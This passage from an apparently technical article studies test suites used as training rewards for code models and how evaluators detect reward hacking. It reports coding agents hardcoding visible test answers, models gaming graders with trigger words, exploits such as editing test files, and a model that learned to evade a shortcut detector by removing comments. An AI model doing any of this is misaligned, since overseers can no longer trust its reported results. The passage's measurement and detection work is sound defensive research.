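|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 7,538 problems | CodeContests | 7.7% of 97,994 | 46.3% of 97,994 |
| | *CodeContests+* | 8.6% of 97,994 | 31.6% of 97,994 |
| | TACO | 11.5% of 97,994 | 26.9% of 97,994 |
| | HardTests | 12.1% of 97,994 | 25.8% of 97,994 |
| | *AutoCode* | 3.7% of 97,994 | 14.1% of 97,994 |
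| The same researchers, 720 newer problems | *AutoCode* | 1.3% of about 17,820 | 1.2% of about 5,940 |
| Shi and colleagues, 1,000 problems with ordinary checkers | *CodeContests+* | 14.3% | 4.0% |
| | With attack tests | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| The same researchers, 1,000 problems with custom checkers | *CodeContests+* | 16.0% | 3.4% |
| | With attack tests | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| Ma and colleagues, 270 problems | Their method | 9.4% of about 11,200 | not part of the comparison |
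| *Before the Model Learns the Bug* | Toy grader with hidden tests | 0 of 100 | no correct programs |
| Rajan | SWE-bench Verified | 14 of 49 tasks | not part of the audit |
| | R2E-Gym | 4 of 16 tasks | not part of the audit |

The first five rows are directly comparable because every suite judged the same submissions. The rows from before and after the attack tests were added are also comparable, though those tests may have been fitted to some of the submissions. The two *AutoCode* results can't show whether the system improved, because the problems, the program authors and the model that wrote the tests all changed.

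*CodeContests+* rejected 31.6% of correct submissions in one study and about 4% in another, by Shi and colleagues. They had removed invalid tests and improved the checkers, but that explains little of the difference, because even before those repairs the suite rejected only 4.7% of correct submissions to the problems with custom checkers. They also used different problems, ran only C++ programs, and copied Codeforces' compiler setup, any of which might matter. A suite's error rate therefore depends partly on the system that runs it, and an evaluator who adopts a published suite should measure the rate again on the grading machine.

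The last two rows count tasks that accepted at least one wrong patch, so they can't be compared with percentages of programs. If a suite had an independent 10% chance of accepting each deliberately wrong patch, it would accept at least one of three such patches 27% of the time.

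## Using the tests as a training reward

If a test suite accepts a wrong program during an evaluation, one score comes out too high. In RLVR, the same mistake also makes the model more likely to write that program again, and a fixed suite repeats the mistake on every attempt. For example, if no best run in a largest-run suite crosses a zero or a negative number, the positives-only program gets full reward every time. Random errors are less persistent. A flaky test may reject a correct program once and accept it the next time, but over many attempts correct programs still get more reward than wrong ones.

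### Three tests against 105

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how such repeated errors affect training. Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on the same 250 MBPP tasks, changing only the tests that decided the reward. One version used MBPP's original tests, about 3 per task. The other used only the automatically generated extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. Each version ran for 400 training steps with each of five random seeds. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the method and the criterion for success before seeing any results.

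The training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests. Zhang then tried both versions of the model on 292 other tasks, always scoring them with extra tests. The models trained on the extra tests did only 0.20 points better, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74.

Looser grading explains nearly all of the additional reward. The paper's figures imply 32,000 attempts per version. With the original tests, about 58.8% of attempts earned the reward, but 2,821 of those (8.8% of all attempts) failed the extra tests. Excluding those failures leaves 50.0%, close to the 50.4% that earned the reward in the other version.

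In an exploratory part of the study, Zhang examined all 2,821 programs and verified 1,342 of them (47.57%) as wrong. This percentage is record-weighted, meaning that every rewarded attempt counts equally, so a few tasks with many such attempts affect it strongly. Averaging the percentages of the individual tasks gives 80.8%. In many of the remaining cases, the fault lay in the extra tests or the task description:

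| Task | Why the extra tests rejected the code |
|---|---|
| Find the longest run of capital letters | The reference solution has a bug, so 48 of 102 tests expect a wrong answer, such as 0 instead of 1 for "Aaa" |
| Add up squares | Three inputs are decimals, although the task allows only integers |
| Drop names that start with a lowercase letter | The reference solution also drops names with a capital letter later on |
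| Check whether brackets balance | One test uses an empty expression, which the task doesn't mention |
| A task with very large test inputs | The code was correct but too slow |

The estimated share of wrong programs fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57% as Zhang's reviews found more of these cases. Treating every failure on the stronger suite as a false acceptance by the weaker one would have given roughly twice the true count.

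Throughout training, about 15% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests. The untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, and a search for signs of deliberate cheating found none. Zhang concludes that training selected existing mistakes rather than teaching new exploits. Two other small models gave similar results, and the share didn't grow when Zhang trained them for 800 steps. For one of the two, though, the experiment had about a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise.

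Zhang limits these conclusions to short tasks, a few hundred steps and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models also improved little. Their scores on the other tasks rose by only 1.6 to 2.9 points in either version, so a gap at the top of the confidence interval would be about a third of the improvement. By the same counts as before, each step covered two tasks with eight attempts each, so a run returned to each task only about three times and a repeated error had little time to affect training.

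Zhang's method for finding weak test suites is useful regardless of the size of the effect. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share was a good predictor of which tasks would receive the most questionable rewards (rank correlation of 0.80). Eighteen tasks accounted for about half of the questionable rewards, so an evaluator could start by repairing the suites for those tasks.

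### Stronger tests on larger tasks

Liu and colleagues found a larger effect when they trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 4,889 real software tasks. They trained it once with the tasks' original tests and once with strengthened ones. The model trained with the stronger tests solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified problems after 200 steps, while the one trained with the original tests never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps.

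During training, the model appeared to do better with the original, weaker tests. By step 250, it had passed 40.9% of the tasks on all eight attempts with those tests, compared with 29.0% with the stronger ones.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Liu and colleagues chose only tasks whose original tests had accepted a wrong fix, while Zhang's untrained model exposed weak tests in 77 of 250 tasks. The larger model may also have had more to learn from correct rewards. But most of Liu and colleagues' comparisons used a single seed, so part of the difference could be chance.

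### Random errors and Youden's index

Youden's index, J, measures how well a grader separates correct programs from wrong ones:

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate.

J is also a correct program's chance of earning the reward minus a wrong program's chance. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a coin flip. By Zhou and colleagues' figures, J is 0.46 for the original CodeContests tests and 0.82 for the *AutoCode* tests.

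Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modeled how the share of wrong programs, p, changes during training. In their model,

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong programs gradually disappear, and errors only slow this down. If J is zero, the share doesn't change on average, and if J is negative, wrong programs take over. When the researchers added random errors to the rewards for Python tasks, accuracy rose or fell as the model predicts.

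The results don't depend on J alone, however. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports the final scores from this experiment at J = 0.3. The score was 16.0 when false rejections were the more common error and 14.6 when false acceptances were, compared with 20.8 without errors.

In the model, the grader accepts every wrong program with the same probability. A fixed suite instead always accepts some wrong programs and always rejects others. If it accepts the positives-only program, that program earns the same reward as the correct one, and J for the pair is 0. Rad and colleagues also show that when several kinds of program are equally good, training tends to settle on the one that was most common at the start. If the same reasoning applies here, training could settle on the positives-only program just because it was more common at the start.

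Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random reward errors on programming tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi, reversing every reward in up to 15% of the groups of attempts left the best score within 2 points of error-free training. Reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the broader claim that training tolerates errors well. It argues that randomly reversing grades poorly imitates the errors of graders that apply fixed rules, and that an earlier study's supposedly wrong training data contained correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes correcting for the grader's errors, but such corrections assume that the errors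 are independent and that their rates can be estimated.

### Errors a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted repeatable errors in a grader for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In one version, the grader accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about training step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer the model gave, and progress stalled. A test that allows too much error in decimals could have the same effect.

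In two other versions, the grader accepted any answer that contained a certain word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct grader but stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", which the model could add without changing its calculation. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result. The initial error rate didn't predict the damage, and training could collapse even if the model rarely triggered the error at first.

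Zhang did not see this kind of collapse, probably because the mistakes on MBPP were specific to individual tasks. The word "python" earned a reward on every sum, while a program that wrongly passes the tests for one MBPP task is usually useless on the next. Removing exploits that work on every task, such as storing the visible answers, is therefore more urgent than adding a missing edge case to one test suite.

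### False rejections

False rejections mostly delayed training in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues. When the grader rejected correct answers in a common format, the model first learned to avoid that format and then reached nearly the same accuracy as with a correct grader. A model trained on programming tasks can't always adapt this way. If a test requires an exact error message that the task never mentions, the model may never produce it and so learn nothing from the task.

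Rejecting correct answers can noticeably hurt training, even in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that Xu's team checked 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5% were correct. Fixing these false rejections during training raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46.

Plesner and colleagues compared the two errors. With 50% false rejections and 5% false acceptances, the best test score was 0.896, and with the rates reversed it was 0.878. With both at 50%, it was 0.781. They warn that these results don't show which error is worse in general, because individual runs vary by chance and swapping the two rates also changes the grader's overall accuracy unless half of the attempts are correct.

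### Choosing inputs for each attempt

Drawing fresh inputs for each attempt makes some grading errors random instead of repeated. Suppose an evaluator draws 50 lists of three integers from −10 to 10. The positives-only program fails on 4.2% of such lists, so it has about a 12% chance of passing all 50. If the evaluator reuses the same 50 lists throughout training, the program always passes or always fails. With fresh lists each time, it passes on about 12% of attempts, while a correct program always passes.

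Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the model did not exploit a false acceptance that occurred only half the time. But fresh inputs help only if the generator can produce an input on which the wrong program fails. And if the model never writes a correct program, a wrong program that passes 12% of the time still gets more reward than one that never passes.

All attempts in a group should get the same inputs. Suppose 16 attempts all contain the all-negative bug, and the evaluator tests each on its own 12 random lists of two numbers. Each attempt has a 4.6% chance of passing, so in 53% of such groups at least one passes. If exactly one passes, it gets an advantage of +3.87, although the other 15 programs have the same bug. With shared inputs, all 16 get the same verdict and every advantage is zero. Shared inputs are also supported by the finding that errors in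 individual rewards do more harm than errors in whole groups.

The evaluator can arrange this by computing the seed from a secret, the task's name and the training step:

```python
import hashlib

def seed_for(secret, task, step):
    text = f"{secret}/{task}/{step}"
    return int(hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()[:16], 16)
```

Every attempt at a task in the same step then gets the same tests, and the next visit to the task gets new ones. A solver without the secret can't predict the tests.

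### All-or-nothing or partial credit

With an all-or-nothing reward, the model may learn nothing from a difficult task for a long time because no attempt passes every test. Rewarding the share of tests passed lets the model learn from partly successful attempts, but it can also reinforce hardcoding. The table compares the two rewards for a group of four programs tested on many random lists of two numbers.

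| Program | Share of tests passed | Advantage, partial credit | Advantage, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | +0.98 | +1.73 |
| Table | 5.0% | −1.67 | −0.58 |
| Table with fallback | 77.6% | +0.35 | −0.58 |
| All-negative bug | 77.3% | +0.34 | −0.58 |

With partial credit, training reinforces the table-with-fallback program slightly more than the honest attempt with the all-negative bug. All-or-nothing rewards are safer when the model already solves some of the tasks and the evaluator trusts the tests. If the model needs partial credit to get started, the evaluator can give it only for passing every test in a category, such as all the lists with a negative number between two positive ones, so that a program doesn't earn credit for a few lucky answers.

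### How a hidden suite wears out

As in programming contests, each verdict reveals a little about the hidden tests. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, and a score out of 100 carries up to 6.7 bits.

A short calculation shows how quickly a hidden suite can wear out. Suppose an evaluator draws n tests at random and uses them on a program written without any knowledge of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that the measured pass rate is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). A solver who has seen k yes-or-no verdicts could have ended up with any of 2ᵏ programs, depending on the answers. To cover them all, the evaluator multiplies the chance by 2ᵏ. For 95% confidence, the possible error is then

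ε = √((k ln 2 + ln 40) / 2n).

| Verdicts seen by the solver | Possible error with 1,000 hidden tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 19 points |
| 1,000 | 59 points |

To keep the same accuracy, the number of hidden tests has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of verdicts. This is a worst case that assumes the solver uses every verdict as cleverly as possible, which few solvers do.

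An evaluator can make the tests wear out more slowly by revealing less about the scores. If it reports a score only when the score reaches a new multiple of 5 points, and otherwise reports no improvement, it will report at most 20 scores. The possible error after 1,000 submissions then falls from 59 points to 22.

A training run collects thousands of verdicts from the reward tests, so its score on them has no useful guarantee of this kind. The evaluator needs a second set of tests, preferably on different tasks, that never affects the reward. Using this second set to choose the best of 16 saved versions of a model reveals only four bits of information about the set. Liu and colleagues used one set of 483 problems both to choose a version and to report its score. With a set of that size, choosing among 16 versions raises the possible error from 6.2 to 8.2 points.

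Liu and colleagues' longer training run shows why a separate set matters. Their system stopped training on tasks that the model had mastered and kept counting them as solved. Between steps 250 and 450, the model was forgetting tasks that the system no longer checked, so the training score fell by only 3.4% while the score on SWE-bench Verified fell by 13.4%.

### The cost of running the tests

Chambon and colleagues found that the original tests in their contest collection took an average of 0.088 seconds each. The table uses that average to estimate the testing time on one processor core for a run the size of Zhang's (6,400 attempts) and for a million attempts.

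| Tests per attempt | One attempt | 6,400 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 seconds | 28 minutes | 3 days |
| 100 | 8.8 seconds | 16 hours | 102 days |
| 1,000 | 88 seconds | 6.5 days | 2.8 years |

Spreading the work over 1,000 cores would reduce the 2.8 years to about a day. An all-or-nothing grader can also stop at the first failure, while a grader that gives partial credit must always run the full suite. On random lists of three numbers, the positives-only program fails after 24 tests on average, so the all-or-nothing grader would rarely have to run all 1,000.

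Tests with large inputs take longer to run. Chambon and colleagues also generated tests meant to expose slow programs, and 5% of those took longer than about 1.3 seconds. A hundred tests of that length would take over two minutes per attempt. An evaluator can save time by running many small tests and only a few large ones.

Running the tests on the machines that train the model makes timing unreliable, because the programs compete with the training for processor time. When Chambon and colleagues reran unchanged programs this way, the programs' speed rankings against human solutions moved by 41.2 percentage points on average. The researchers moved the tests to separate machines, which costs more but matters whenever a time limit can decide the reward.

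## Deciding what a failed hidden test shows

A program that passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one may contain stored answers, follow a rule that is only partly right, or have an unintentional bug. It may also be correct, if the hidden test is faulty. An all-or-nothing grader withholds the reward in every case, but the evaluator still needs to know the cause. A faulty test needs repair before it rejects more correct programs. Frequent hardcoding is a reason to change the visible tests or the reward, while an occasional unintentional bug needs no action.

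### Five checks in order

The evaluator first checks the test by running the validator on its input, then running the reference solution and any other correct programs at hand. A problem in *EvilGenie* shows why the reference alone isn't enough. Given N, a program has to print positive integers A and M such that N is the smallest positive n for which M divides Aⁿ − 1. For N = 1, any positive A works with M = 1, but the grader accepts only A = 20250126 and M = 1. It therefore rejects almost every correct program except the solution that produced that answer.

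Next, the evaluator reruns the submission on the failed test to rule out flakiness. If the test timed out, rerunning it with a much longer limit distinguishes a slow program from a wrong one. In a study by Gabor and colleagues, which allowed six seconds per test, four legitimate programs passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Three used an inefficient algorithm, and the fourth missed an edge case.

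Each of those four failed exactly one hidden test, so the third check is to count the failures. A single failure is typical of an edge case or a time limit, while a program that fails nearly every test probably has no working method. But the count also depends on which tests are in the suite. The honest program with the all-negative bug would fail half of the hidden largest-run tests if half of them used all-negative lists.

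The fourth check changes one number at a time in the visible inputs and compares the program's answers with the reference solution's:

```python
def neighbors(xs):
    for i in range(len(xs)):
        for step in (-1, 1):
            yield xs[:i] + [xs[i] + step] + xs[i + 1:]
```

Finally, someone reads the code, looking for inputs or answers from the visible tests written as constants and for commands that open the test file. A script can do much of this. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, collected programs that a small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote for contest problems. Among programs that passed the visible tests, a classifier with seven simple features, such as the share of visible answers that appear in the code, ranked a shortcut as more suspect than a genuine solution to the same problem about 98% of the time.

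The evaluator can delete suspicious code and rerun the visible tests to see how much of the score depended on it. When the stored answers are deleted, the table program passes none of the three visible tests, while the table-with-fallback program still passes two.

The table shows the results of the last three checks on the four wrong programs, using the six hidden tests from the earlier measurement example. The three visible lists have nine elements in total, so raising or lowering one element at a time by 1 gives 18 new inputs.

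| Program | Hidden tests failed | Changed visible inputs failed | Stored answers in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 6 of 6 | 18 of 18 | yes |
| Table with fallback | 3 of 6 | 4 of 18 | yes |
| Positives only | 2 of 6 | 0 of 18 | no |
| All-negative bug | 1 of 6 | 0 of 18 | no |

The table-with-fallback program fails four times out of 18, each time on a neighbor of [2, 3]. It is right on [2, 3] itself and wrong on every neighbor of it, which is hard to explain without a stored answer. The total alone could pass for an ordinary bug, so the evaluator should look at the results for each visible test separately. The other two programs are right on every neighbor, so they follow a rule. Their failures show where each rule gives wrong answers, but not whether the author of the positives-only program misread the task or settled for a rule that fitted the tests.

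When there are too many failures to read, the wrong outputs give a quick hint about which programs are shortcuts. In a sample of 319 programs that had passed the visible tests, Jiang and colleagues flagged the 119 whose wrong outputs on hidden inputs were empty, constant or copied from the visible answers. A language model that read the code confirmed 82 of them as shortcuts and found 7 that this rule had missed. The other 37 flagged programs were genuine attempts that crashed, ran out of time or printed a constant because of a bug. The rule would also wrongly flag the program with the all-negative bug, because it returns 0 whenever it is wrong.

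### The failures in EvilGenie

To study such failures, Gabor and colleagues took 154 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench and withheld a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. They tested three coding agents: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the agents ten minutes per problem and didn't tell them about the hidden tests. The test script showed the agents the expected output whenever a visible test failed. A person reviewed the submissions that any of five language-model judges flagged as suspicious, that failed only hidden tests, or that came with edited test files.

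The paper gives its results as percentages. For Claude Code on the 145 problems without known faults in their tests, they correspond to these counts:

| | Passed all tests | Passed only the visible tests | Failed a visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate attempt | 61 | 2 | 49 |
| Hardcoded | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Partial rule | 3 | 3 | 24 |

Six programs passed only the visible tests, and one of them was hardcoded. Across all three agents, nine programs on these problems passed only the visible tests. Four were legitimate attempts, three were partial rules and two were hardcoded. An evaluator who called all nine hardcoded would have been wrong about seven.

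The hidden tests made Claude Code's score more accurate. Its solutions passed the visible tests on 70 of the 145 problems and all the tests on 64. The review lowered the count to 61 by excluding three partial rules, which had passed every test because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly. Another of its partial rules solved small inputs by brute force and returned 0 for large ones.

Hidden tests were much less useful for finding every attempt at hardcoding. Two of Claude Code's three hardcoded programs had failed a visible test because the agent had stored only some of the answers. (The paper's text gives the number that failed as three, but its tables give two.) Jiang and colleagues found that, of about 60,000 programs that failed the visible tests, 7% were unsuccessful attempts to hardcode answers or add special cases. A study of how often models cheat would miss all of these attempts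 if it examined only programs that passed the visible tests.

Codex hardcoded a solution to one of the 145 problems, and Gemini hardcoded none. On the nine problems with ambiguous or faulty tests, Codex hardcoded four, Claude Code three and Gemini two. The contrast is large, though nine problems are too few for precise rates. One hardcoded program from each agent also passed the hidden tests for its problem. Until someone repairs an ambiguous or faulty test, its result is not good evidence about the program, whether the program passes or fails.

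Gabor and colleagues compare these rates with ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests are deliberately wrong or contradictory. On its LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated about 0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 5%, compared with 44% and 33% here. They suggest that models may be more likely to hardcode an answer that is correct but arbitrary than one that is wrong.

### The same failure under different instructions

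How strongly a failed hidden test points to hardcoding depends on how common hardcoding is. In the main experiment by Jiang and colleagues with protected tests, the instructions told the model that recognizing the example inputs and printing their answers would count as success. A language model then classified 41,252 programs that had passed the visible tests:

| Classification | Programs |
|---|---|
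| Honest and correct | 16,408 |
| Honest but wrong | 8,354 |
| Hardcoded | 9,827 |
| Special cases for visible inputs | 6,663 |

All but 150 of the programs in the last two groups failed the hidden tests. If the honest but wrong programs also failed them, about a third of the failures were honest attempts, even though the instructions openly allowed shortcuts.

The researchers then removed that permission and collected 4,000 new attempts. Only 37 (0.9%) contained a shortcut, and about half of those passed the visible tests. If honest programs that passed the visible tests were wrong as often as before, only about one in 20 hidden-test failures would come from a shortcut, compared with two in three under the original instructions. An evaluator can estimate this share for a particular model by reading a few dozen of its failures before deciding how to treat the rest.

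### A language model as judge

The language-model judges in *EvilGenie* saw only the problem statement and the final code. The table compares GPT-5's judgments with the hidden test results for the Codex and Claude Code submissions to the 145 problems.

| Method | Hardcoded programs found | Legitimate programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Passes visible tests, fails a hidden one | 2 of 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 4 of 4 | 1 |

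Gabor and colleagues conclude that judges are highly effective in unambiguous cases and that hidden tests add little to them, but they have little evidence for this. The paper reports 12 positive cases among 308 submissions, although its tables add up to 11, and only four of those come from the 145 problems. A judge that finds all four could still miss up to 53% of such programs. The oldest judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, missed all four. The reviewers also checked only some of the programs that nothing had flagged, so they may have overlooked one that passed every hidden test and that no judge caught.

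GPT-5's mistakes on the nine other problems suggest that showing the judge the visible tests and the failed hidden test would be an easy way to help with both misses and false alarms. Both submissions it missed contained special code to output "3 0" for the input 27, which a faulty test expected even though the task allowed only positive integers. GPT-5 hadn't seen the tests, so the code may have looked like an honest error. Two of its false alarms were programs that calculated the right number and then adjusted the decimal places to match known tests.

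### Why judges did worse on TRACE

Judges did much worse in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026). The paper's benchmark, TRACE, has 517 transcripts of coding sessions, 249 of them honest. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read one transcript at a time and 63% when it compared transcripts in groups.

These scores average two F1 scores, one for hacked and one for honest transcripts, so they aren't the share of hacks found. With this mix of transcripts, a judge that raised no false alarms would score 45% if it caught only about one hack in eight. Claude Opus 4.5 similarly raised no false alarms but missed very many hacks.

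The judges in TRACE had a harder job because they read conversations with an average of 26 messages, including commands and their results, rather than one short program for a precisely stated problem. The transcripts cover 54 types of exploit, including changing tests, padding code with comments, and filling a cache with expected results. The researchers had a model invent the sessions. They told it to make the hacks subtle and to also write honest sessions that would take effort to recognize as honest. Some of the simulated users accepted the hack, and judges often took this as a sign that nothing was wrong.

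On hardcoding, the two studies' results are closer than the overall scores suggest. Deshpande and colleagues also measured whether judges that detected a hack described its type correctly. The match scores were mostly between 0.6 and 0.95 for exploits aimed at tests, including hardcoded outputs, but between 0 and 0.4 for exploits that involved style, leaked information or misused tools. A judge that does well on hardcoded outputs therefore may not recognize other exploits.

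Comparing several transcripts helped every judge, particularly when most of the transcripts were honest. RLVR already produces a group of attempts at each task, so an evaluator could show the judge several of them together.

### When to use tests first

Tests are the better first step when an evaluator has many submissions and mainly needs to decide which ones deserve credit. They cost less than a judge, and comments in the code can't affect their results. The evaluator can then choose which programs to send to the judge based on what they want to find. The counts below are for Claude Code on the 145 problems and assume a judge that makes no mistakes.

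| Programs sent to the judge | Judge calls | Hardcoded programs found | Partial rules found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed only the visible tests | 6 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 30 |
| Failed any test | 81 | 3 of 3 | 27 of 30 |
| Passed all tests | 64 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 30 |
| All | 145 | 3 of 3 | 30 of 30 |

The first choice is enough to explain a gap between visible and hidden scores, but a study of how often a model hardcodes answers needs the second. The third matters most for a training reward, because its programs are the ones the update reinforces, and the three partial rules among them would earn full reward.

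Fixed rules should also come before a judge when the exploit is already known. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) compared the two on a small office task, not a coding one, in which an agent could raise its score by dropping unfinished orders or marking them complete. Two simple rules caught all 14 exploit attempts, while the judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught 9. Each method wrongly flagged 1 of 35 honest failures. In a later test with an exploit that the rules didn't cover, both methods missed all 25 cases. The judge usually described the agent's actions correctly but didn't recognize them as manipulation. For code, the obvious rule for catching edited tests is a file comparison. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, an untrained judge was excellent at spotting hardcoded answers but poor at spotting changes to the test file.

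Large projects need both hidden tests and a judge from the start. A judge may find nothing suspicious in a program whose parts fail to work together, like the SQL database in SpecBench, but hidden tests expose the failure. If an agent copies a correct solution from the web, a judge can see this in the transcript, while hidden tests can't detect it. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark with optional shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, combines the two methods by giving its judges the final code, a record of the files the agent read and wrote, and the agent's scores on both public and hidden data.

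If the judge's verdict becomes part of the reward, the model can learn to avoid detection. During training, Jiang and colleagues penalized shortcuts flagged by a detector that relied on the words in the code. At first, most shortcuts came with a comment describing them. By step 240 the comments had largely disappeared, the detector missed 339 of 344 shortcuts, and 46% of the programs that passed the visible tests contained shortcuts again. A second detector, which used the model's internal states and had no influence on the reward, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.
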